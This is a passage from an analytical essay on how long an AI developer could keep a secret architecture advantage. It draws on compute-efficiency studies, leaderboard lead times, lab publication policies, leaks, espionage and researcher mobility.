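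These durations start when the holder finishes its model, and they assume the design is still secret then, which is uncertain. Suppose the holder needs six months to test the design and train a model with it. Outsiders can't study the model's behaviour during that time, so the rates add up to 1.5 a year, and the chance that no rival has the design by the end is 47%. A rival that learned it during those months could start its own training run before the holder's model was ready.

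### Why the first rival matters most

The holder's monopoly ends when the first rival gets the design. Suppose four competitors each have a rate of 0.425 a year, which again gives a total of 1.7. Each would take more than two years on average to get the design, and would have a 65% chance of still lacking it after one year. But the monopoly would last only 7 months on average, and a fifth competitor with the same rate would cut that to less than 6 months.

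The remaining lead depends on which rival succeeds first. If that rival has as much compute as the holder, the lead ends once the rival has trained its model. If it has a third as much, the holder keeps a lead of about 5 months. The holder's position also becomes less secure, because a second company now has staff who know the design and may leave. If that company releases open-weight models, everyone learns the design at once.

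### Which assumptions fail first

The lag formula converts compute into progress, which works only if more effective compute reliably produces a better model, and that link is already unreliable. There is good evidence for it over the long run, since general measures of capability have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, the earlier and weaker model, because it focused on post-training. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, so the relationship may hold better for whole research budgets than for single runs. Data on the training compute of closed models have also been scarce since early 2025.

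The same problem appears in test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Scores for models without reasoning training have risen by 6 points a year. If compute drives the index, a tenfold efficiency gain should raise one company's score by about 12 points at the faster rate, or about 5 at the slower one.

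The assumption that the rates are constant is also weak. Few people know about a design when a company first finds it, and outsiders don't yet have a reason to look for it. Once the company releases a surprisingly good model, rivals try to hire its researchers, study its outputs and repeat the discovery. The rates aren't independent either, because the release raises several of them together. Suppose the total rate is 0.6 per year for the first six months and 2.8 per year afterwards. The chance of lasting a year is still 18%, but the average rises from 7 months to more than 8, and the chance of lasting two years drops from 3% to 1%.

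Uncertainty about the rates has a larger, opposite effect. Suppose the total is either 0.5 or 2.9 a year, with equal odds. The average rate is still 1.7, but the chance that the secret lasts a year is now 33% and the chance that it lasts two is 19%. Almost all of the two-year cases come from the lower rate. Since nobody has measured these rates, a forecast that uses only their average will underestimate the chance of a long-lived secret.

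## How far private techniques explain who leads today

Every leading developer already has methods that its rivals lack. If those methods were worth a lot, the developer would have better models than expected from its compute and would stay ahead for a long time. Researchers have tried to measure both effects, but their results cover all private techniques together because no public data set separates architecture from the rest.

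### Separating compute from technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected test scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, with a correction for lucky guesses. The researchers calculated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and fitted this formula:

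ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score and C is its training compute. The left side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that everyone shares. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models, and this is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is the part of each model's score that the other terms don't explain.

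The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β converts it into compute, so a developer term of δ is worth a factor of 10^(δ/β) in compute. This factor is like G in the earlier formulas, except that it covers everything a company does well.

By this measure, shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, about 3× a year. Compute explained 32% of the differences in score among all 809 models. Developer effects explained 14% to 18% in the main result and up to 34% when the researchers analyzed the major companies' larger and smaller models separately. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remained unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, after accounting for release period and compute, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those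 at the 10th.

The next table converts the study's developer terms into compute factors. Each factor compares a company with a group of small developers.

| Developer | Developer term (standard error) | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60.5 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
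| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

The largest factors belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, neither of which was leading the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found weak evidence that developers of smaller models tend to be more efficient, perhaps because experiments are easier to repeat at small scale.

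Among the four companies competing for the best model (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), the most efficient was only about 2.2 times as efficient as the least. By the lag formula, that is a lead of 3 to 4 months. In a separate regression on the larger half of the major developers' models, the gap is about 6.6 times, or 8 months, but that sample has only 61 models. The ranking is also doubtful, because the study puts xAI first of the four, while Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The standard errors for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are too large to show that any of the three differs from a small developer.

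### What a developer effect contains

A developer effect covers much more than a secret architecture. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality data, teacher models and good engineering as possible sources. The compute formula counts only the tokens a model itself trained on. It leaves out the teacher's compute, so a small model that learned from a large model's outputs looks very efficient.

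The developer term would also miss part of a breakthrough's effect. The term is constant over time, so much of the benefit of a company's 2024 discovery would end up in the remainders of its later models. A design like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, would give its owner a larger β. The researchers found no significant difference in β between periods, but they had too few models to test whether it differed between companies. The study therefore gives a rough idea of what private techniques were worth in general, but very little information about any one of them.

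### The frontier result

The study's best-known finding is that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The researchers took the best model from the first period in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score among the terms of the formula. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. In log-odds, GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's worse performance than expected for its size and developer subtracted 1.3.

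This comparison has two problems. Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier in 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 months earlier, with about 26 times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website that publishes guesses about the size of closed models, and it is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. Together these choices give a 5,000-fold rise in compute in under two years, while the trend of 5× a year would give less than a 25-fold rise. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model's shortfall would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5.

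Compute would still be the largest contributor. It also stayed the largest when Mertens and colleagues removed the 16 models whose sizes came from that website, and again when they used a mathematics test instead of MMLU-Pro.

Below the frontier, techniques matter much more. Among major developers, the smallest model that could score 15% needed 50 times less compute at the end of the period than at the start, and private and shared techniques contributed about equally to the reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Private techniques have mostly helped companies improve small models. The authors conclude that no company is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute, although they think technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

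The study's data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, a type that OpenAI began releasing in late 2024, because the study had no figures for the compute these models use when they answer. The exclusion matters because the method used to train them was probably the most valuable private technique of those years. When the researchers included the ten models, frontier progress depended less on scale, but scale remained the main driver. Nobody has published a comparable study of the period since, when reasoning models became the leading models and companies disclosed even less about compute.

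### How long leads have lasted

Lead times can be measured without knowing a model's compute. Epoch AI measured how long each top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept first place before a new release beat it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took first place in turn, and the median one held it for about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1, its first full reasoning model, led the longest, at 98 days.

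GPT-4's long lead fits the finding about compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 90 times as much as training Falcon-40B, an open-weight model released the same spring. Comparable estimates are mostly missing for closed rivals of the time, so compute may not be the whole explanation.

The seven-week median describes models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a better one. Counted by company, Epoch AI's dates and scores give much longer leads:

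| Period | Company with the top model | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 to 25 March 2025 | OpenAI | 194 |
| 25 March to 16 April 2025 | Google | 22 |
| 16 April to 18 November 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| 18 November to 11 December 2025 | Google | 23 |
| From 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | Still leading in June 2026 |

OpenAI therefore led for all but about six weeks of those 21 months, though its lead was usually small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, scored 156.3 against 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro, a gap of about six weeks at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. GPT-5.4 Pro also uses extra compute on each answer. The ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 156.2, slightly below Anthropic's model.

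In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's table, 161 to 160. A later version of the table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Both differences are within the margin of error. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and recalculates old scores as it adds tests. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several of the leads would be moderately longer.

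### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models and Chinese developers (largely the same companies) trail the frontier by months. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was at the level of the best Chinese model. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3 months. A newer one, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to May 2026, found a lag of 4 months since January.

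Later estimates of the Chinese lag vary. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers and publishes on AI risk, put it at six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests. According to Inc. Russia, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and American companies make their models harder to copy.

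Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the gap in test scores fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in October. On LiveBench, the test used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. This gap is a poor guide to how many months DeepSeek trails, because scores bunch together as they approach the maximum. A few weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware.

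Many AI safety researchers who follow the companies closely take these short lags as evidence that the companies have few secret methods. They argue that open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier despite having less compute and worse data, so a gap in methods can't explain much of the lag. These researchers accept that there have been exceptions, where one company knew something first, such as the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute and the training method for reasoning models.

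80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI compute, and that on compute alone researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. The lag formula roughly agrees, giving 12 months for k = 16 and g = 15. The real lag is six and a half months, which in the formula corresponds to a compute disadvantage of only 4.3 times. China therefore seems to be offsetting a factor of about 3.7 by other means, and much of that is probably distillation.

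But that 3.7 is a net figure. If distillation and China's own inventions were worth a combined factor of 10, American companies could hold secrets worth a factor of 2.7 and the lag would be the same. A short lag therefore shows that followers can keep up in ability, but it is weaker evidence that they know the leaders' methods. Some open-weight scores may also be inflated, because developers can train models on material that resembles the test questions.

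### Why a tenfold compute gap outweighs technique

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether better techniques could let a developer compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. It argues that an improvement adopted by both sides leaves the gap at tenfold, so a technique helps the developer with less compute catch up only if it helps that developer much more than its rivals.

A company short of chips could try to invent better methods faster. It has a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while a company with enormous training runs loses more when a risky idea fails. But the richer company can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models,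 scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying the leaders' methods helps smaller companies catch up less than it seems to, because the leaders also learn from them. Large companies read small companies' papers and can inspect their open-weight models. As a rough guide to the size of these spillovers, Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Market value is a different measure, but the result does not suggest a tenfold effect. Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's outputs does favour poorer companies and might help them by a factor of several, though it calls the evidence patchy.

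Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference, but that a large breakthrough could change this. Most of its argument concerns techniques that both sides end up with. A secret architecture helps only its owner while it stays secret, so a small company that found one ten times as compute-efficient would cancel a tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI considers original discoveries of that size rare. The one possible example it names is the reasoning model. OpenAI invented it, and OpenAI already had a great deal of compute. If that pattern holds, a company that already leads in compute will probably make the next such discovery.

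### What a hidden advantage would look like

Outsiders can't list techniques they have never heard of, so small measured effects do not prove that no large secret exists. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes the same worry in Washington about China. People there fear that tests do not capture everything and that China has a "secret advantage" that will soon speed it up. Qian argues that this fear persists because no test result can dispel it, even though evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind.

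The worry can be tested to some extent, because a secret technique should still produce models that are better than their compute explains. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the 41-fold spread within developers corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.3-fold, if the unexplained differences follow a bell curve. About one model in six would then beat its expected efficiency by a factor of 4 through ordinary variation, and about one in 18 by a factor of 10. A secret tenfold gain in a single model would therefore be hard to tell from chance, but a hundredfold gain would stand out at once, as would a tenfold gain that appeared in one release after another.

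This test needs good compute figures, which outsiders lack for the closed models where a secret is most likely. A company could also use a very efficient design to cut its costs, and then its scores would look normal and the difference would appear only in its accounts. Outsiders would probably have noticed an advantage as large as the transformer's over older designs, but they could easily have missed a G of 3 or 4.

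Public scores are also an imperfect measure of a lead because they describe models on sale. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Anthropic did not put its Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, and Epoch AI's table lists an early version with no score. These delays distort a measured lead only when they differ between companies. If the leader waits six months and its rivals wait two, its real lead is four months longer than the measured one. Competition usually pushes companies to release quickly, but a company that knew it was far ahead would feel less of that pressure. The measurement would therefore be least accurate when one company has a large lead, which is the case that matters most here.

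A long lead in one field can also barely show in a general index. If a field made up a tenth of an index that simply averaged its tests, a year's lead in that field would add only about five weeks to the overall lead. Epoch AI's index combines more than 50 tests in a more complicated way, but the effect is similar. Some evidence suggests that gaps are wider in particular fields. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Open-weight models were also about 7 months behind on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI. In mathematics, Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied 186-fold within developers, compared with 41-fold on the general test, and that private techniques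 played a somewhat larger role.

The cybersecurity and furniture results compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the spread in mathematics is between models from the same company. None of these results shows one frontier company far ahead of the others in a single field. Still, an architecture with abilities the old design lacks might first appear as a large gain on a few tests, with little change in the overall ranking.

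## What laboratories publish, withhold and lose to leaks and theft

A new architecture spreads fastest when its inventors publish it. Google published the transformer in 2017, so anyone who wanted to build a language model could read how it worked. Since then the leading companies have largely stopped describing their designs. Information about them can still get out when employees talk, companies expose files by mistake, or thieves and spies steal it.

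### From open papers to closed reports

In 2019, OpenAI described the architecture, data and training algorithms of GPT-2. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost no such information. Pilz and colleagues, who make this comparison, say the industry has grown more reluctant to publish because the methods are competitively valuable and could be misused. They thought that efficiency gains were by then spreading mainly through employees who switched companies.

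Google kept publishing for longer. Its subsidiary DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had made papers harder to publish (extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Three former researchers said the group was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. Managers blocked some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use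 now." These claims about DeepMind's restrictions all come from anonymous sources in one investigation, though the details are specific.

Six months is a long delay when the median top-ranked model has held first place for only about seven weeks since early 2024. If a rival first learned of a technique from the delayed paper and then needed three months for a training run, Google would have the technique to itself for at least nine months from the day the paper was ready. That is long enough to get most of the benefit of a small improvement, so Google would lose little by publishing afterwards. A design like the transformer, whose advantage grows as its owner scales up, would still be worth hiding after nine months. A company therefore has the most reason to permanently withhold the papers that matter most for a lasting lead.

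Meta tightened its rules later in 2025. The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group* reported that FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, had to put its papers through an extra review. Meta was also pressing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. heise online's *FAIR* reports that a Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing. Both accounts can be true, because a review can delay and discourage papers without forbidding any.

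### How much companies disclose now

The best systematic evidence comes from an annual scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the water used in training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed, because the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added four developers, none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training compute. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves,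 down from 74%, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which helps run the index.

Few of the index's 100 indicators bear on a secret architecture. Four cover the model itself: its basic properties, including size and general architecture; a detailed description of that architecture; any models it derives from; and the compute needed to run a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing on any of them. Anthropic scored on at least one, though not necessarily for describing its architecture. The index also predates the current frontier. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models covered.

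Companies have also cut back on safety documents. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that AI safety researchers criticized Google and Meta for the brevity of their model cards, which describe a model and its tests, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. These documents are meant to inform the public about risks, but they are also among the few places where outsiders might find clues to how a company built its model.

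### What open developers give to closed ones

DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on the index, although both release their models' weights, which makes the architectures public. They lost points mainly for not disclosing other things, such as training data and how people use the models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, also releases weights.

DeepSeek usually explains its designs as well. For example, it published the fix that keeps the hyper-connections in V4 stable in a deep network. An engineer at a closed American laboratory can read the fix, compare it with the released weights and try it in the company's own model without telling anyone. Outsiders can't tell whether a closed laboratory has done this, but the leaders of such laboratories do follow DeepSeek's work closely. Amodei, for instance, publicly assessed its mixture-of-experts designs within weeks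 of their release.

A closed developer can therefore combine public improvements with its private ones. An improvement that everyone adopts leaves the gaps between developers unchanged, so openness elsewhere doesn't reduce the lead a secret provides, unless the secret design is so unusual that public improvements don't fit it. Hyper-connections change the path between layers, so they might work in many layered networks, but FlashAttention would be useless in a network without attention. A developer with a very different architecture would have to find its own equivalents of nine years of public work on the transformer.

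### Why companies publish, and what full closure would cost

Companies have published partly because researchers want them to. A researcher's reputation depends on work that other scientists can read, and one account of DeepMind's early days, quoted by Sifted, says the company promised research without any need to make money. The dispute at Meta shows the risk of changing such terms. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, told colleagues in September 2025 that perhaps he should quit as its chief scientist. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that he announced his departure in November. The publication rule was only one possible reason. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links his thoughts of leaving partly to Meta's choice of another chief scientist for its superintelligence laboratories.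 He had also openly rejected the company's focus on language models.

Companies can also lose staff by publishing, because a paper names people whom competitors could hire. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that friends had told him ByteDance emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

Publishing a design also encourages other people to improve it. After Google published the transformer, researchers elsewhere invented FlashAttention and rotary embeddings, both of which Google can use. Chip makers and software writers have spent years adapting their products to the transformer. A company with a secret architecture gets no such help and has to write much of its own software, as DeepSeek had to even for a design it published.

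A secret breakthrough would also get no outside criticism. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) consider what AI developers could learn from computer security, where experts long ago stopped trusting systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work. They trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy stole the system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a sound design can add some protection, but they see a danger in relying on secrecy and in losing the outsiders who would have found the flaws.

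A cipher's owner can publish the method because the security lies in a key, whereas an AI company's architecture is itself the valuable secret. Kerckhoffs's advice to plan for the method becoming known still applies. If the design may get out, the company needs other advantages that a thief cannot copy quickly, such as chips and engineering skill.

Companies weigh these benefits against what happened with the transformer. Google paid for the research, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT and take an early lead. By 2025 this worried Google's investors, and DeepMind's publication rules followed.

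A company that stops publishing while others continue keeps most of the benefits of open research and gives up little. If every company reasons this way, fewer ideas are published. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, has a similar fear. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), she doubts that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, so readily. Slower shared progress would also lengthen the lead a secret provides. By the lag formula, a tenfold gain gives a lead of about 10 months if software improves 3× a year, and 12 months if it improves 2× a year.

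### Secrecy inside the company

A company that decides not to publish still has to control who knows the design. Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or barriers between teams. He thought each laboratory could fix this because probably only dozens of its staff need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, and it could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely.

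Each person who knows the secret adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of passing the design to a rival. With 1,000 insiders, one leak a year would be expected on average, and the secret would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. With 50 insiders, the chance would be 95%. In practice the risk varies widely between people, and one unhappy senior researcher could be a greater risk than hundreds of others.

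Compartments also work less well as a project advances, because more teams join the work and the number of insiders grows. That number is largest around release, when competitors have the most reason to ask questions. Aschenbrenner concedes that more people need to know the basic idea than the details, and if the idea fits in a few lines, the basic version may be all a strong rival needs.

A company can sometimes protect its advantage by hiding a test result instead of an idea. Aschenbrenner gives an example from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him to keep the result secret. The German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite the next year, got the wrong answer and had no published figure to check it against. The German project turned to heavy water,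 a mistake that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. Similarly, if a design looks poor in small tests, as sparse attention did in XLab's, an AI company that has found it works at full scale needs to conceal only that result.

Limits on access to code also protect secrets, but a theft at Google shows how an insider can get around them. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, an employee copied material from Google's source files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time, and Aschenbrenner says it caught him only because he then started prominent companies in China.

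A developer can also keep the finished model in-house or give it to only a few customers. Rivals cannot study its answers or train on them, although staff can still leave and spies can still get in. OpenAI had reportedly finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud by March 2026 and had not yet released it. Anthropic planned to give Claude Mythos first to a small group of customers who would test its uses in cybersecurity. Anthropic's stated reason was safety, but whatever the motive, a slow release keeps competitors away from the model and reduces the revenue that pays for the next one.

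### Gossip and accidents

Aschenbrenner wrote that researchers discussed secrets at parties in San Francisco and that outsiders could look through office windows. Articles and rumours claimed to describe the laboratories' latest methods in detail. A rumour can convey a short idea but rarely the engineering behind it. The listener also has to work out which rumours are true, and testing them takes researchers and compute.

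The best documented recent accident happened at Anthropic in March 2026, when a default setting in its content management system made uploaded files public and exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements reportedly from this leak. In them, Anthropic introduced a new class of model above Opus, its strongest line until then, with dramatically higher scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called it a "step change".

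The published accounts of the files contain nothing about the model's architecture, but competitors did learn that a large improvement was possible. Anthropic's drafts described the model as larger than Opus and very expensive to run, and the company wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release. That suggests scale played a big part in the improvement, though the model could also have a new architecture.

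The exposed system held material that Anthropic was preparing for publication, so the leak is little evidence of how well the company protects its research code. But it shows that a single wrong setting can accidentally reveal a secret, and a similar mistake with training notes would have been far more damaging.

### Espionage

A foreign intelligence service has more ways to steal secrets than a competitor does. It can bribe or threaten employees, place its own people in a company, break into its computers or tamper with equipment before delivery. Aschenbrenner argued that the laboratories were unprepared for these methods. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, rated its protection of model weights at 0 on the 0-to-4 scale in its own safety framework. He thought a company would need level 3 to resist a state like North Korea and level 4 to have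 even a chance against a determined effort by the most capable states. He considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting weights, because a stolen method can improve every later training run, while the weights of a 2024 model would soon be out of date.

He estimated that American secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute to China. By the lag formula, that is 10 to 20 months at equal compute. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. Without better security, he predicted, the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by mid-2026 at the latest.

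The evidence since then is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction but doesn't confirm it. Chinese models have stayed roughly six to nine months behind. Theft could help explain that gap, but so could distillation, China's own research, or American secrets being less valuable than he thought. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. Known cases of theft are also a poor guide to the total, because successful theft can go undetected.

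There is little public information about how security has changed since 2024, especially the security of methods. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed how developers can protect algorithmic secrets as an open research problem. The transparency index has an indicator for measures against the theft of weights but none for the theft of designs. A company might have made large improvements without disclosing them, since a detailed account of its defences would help an attacker.

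Quantitative trading firms are Aschenbrenner's best evidence that private companies can keep valuable secrets. Several people at these firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. An AI developer has a harder task because it needs large engineering teams and sells its model's answers to the public, while a trading firm can use its methods to trade for itself.

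### What secrecy costs in speed

Strict secrecy slows research because teams repeat one another's mistakes and the person who could solve a problem may not be allowed to hear about it. Nobody has measured the size of this slowdown. Aschenbrenner, using 10% as an example, argues that a country should accept it, because research at 90% speed is better than research that rivals steal at once. A single laboratory faces a different choice, because its domestic competitors may not accept the same delay.

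The lag model suggests that a large secret can outweigh a slowdown of this size for years. A threefold gain equals one year of software progress at the usual rate of 3× a year. A company whose software improves 10% more slowly loses a tenth of a year's progress annually, so it would take ten years to use up the gain. If secrecy slowed progress by a third, the gain would last three years. A 1.2× improvement equals only about two months of progress, which the same slowdown would use up in six months. Tight restrictions therefore make more sense around one exceptional project than across a whole laboratory.

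A delay in bringing the new design into use would shorten the lead much more, by a month for each month of delay, because competitors keep improving at their normal pace. Getting a design like hyper-connections to work takes several kinds of specialist, and a small sealed team might take longer to find them. If secrecy added three months to the work, the five-month lead from a threefold gain would shrink to two months.

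## Researchers who change employers and the contracts that delay them

A company can stop publishing and restrict access to its code, but its researchers can still resign and join a competitor. How much the competitor gains depends on what the researcher knows, how much of that knowledge a contract can keep them from using, and how soon they can start the new job.

### What a departing researcher carries

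The easiest thing to carry is the idea, which may be a rule as short as the one behind hyper-connections.

Knowing what failed can be worth more than knowing what worked. A rough outside estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, puts the final training run at about $12 million and the whole project, including trial and error, at about $49 million, though the ratio between the two is partly an assumption. A newly hired researcher who knew which experiments to skip could save a rival much of the other $37 million.

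Tacit knowledge is harder to transfer. Researchers learn how to fix an unstable training run, or which settings still work at large scale, by running experiments and asking colleagues about theirs. Each knows only part of this, and the person who stabilised the training may know little about the memory software used to serve the model to customers. A group that leaves together therefore takes far more knowledge than any one member would. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that knowledge from elsewhere does not replace a company's own experiments.

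Finally, the researcher knows that the design works. A rival that learns this can justify an expensive search for something similar. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the record that other runners soon matched once one man had shown it was possible.

Most departing researchers probably don't take major secrets with them. People inside and outside the companies have guessed that, for those who work on AI safety, an insider's private information is worth about as much as knowing what a well-connected outsider will know two and a half months later. They thought architectural advances had been the least important part of that information. A secret breakthrough would be an exception, because the few people who knew about it would know something much more valuable.

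### What a confidentiality agreement can restrain

A confidentiality agreement is easiest to enforce when an employee copies files, because copying leaves records and the company can show a court exactly what the employee took. The agreement also covers ideas the researcher remembers, but the company has to find out that a rival is using them. It may never find out if the rival keeps its own designs secret, as most leading developers now do.

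Knowledge of failed experiments is even harder to trace. A researcher who knows an experiment failed can pass on that result by advising a new team against it, or by never proposing it.

Know-how also causes a legal problem, because employees may generally take their ordinary skills to a new job. *UK Non-Competes* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin Procter, says that sensitive commercial knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's experience, so a temporary ban on joining a competitor may be justified where narrower terms would not protect the employer enough.

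The company largely reveals that the design works when it releases a surprisingly good model. Before the release, an attentive manager at a rival may infer this from a new recruit who argues strongly for one line of research.

### Moves between AI companies

Several of the people who built GPT-3, including Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The core GPT-3 team had only about 25 members, so the founders took a large share of its experience with them. By one informal guess, Anthropic had a model as good as GPT-3 by the middle of 2021, about six months after it started and a little over a year after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and published its version almost two years after the paper, and that version was probably worse than GPT-3.

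The comparison suggests that experienced people save time, but it is weak evidence about secret designs because GPT-3 used a fairly simple version of the transformer, which OpenAI had described. The difficult part was engineering, so the founders mainly brought tacit knowledge with them. A strong laboratory could also catch up without hiring the GPT-3 team, as DeepMind did when it built a better model by the end of 2020.

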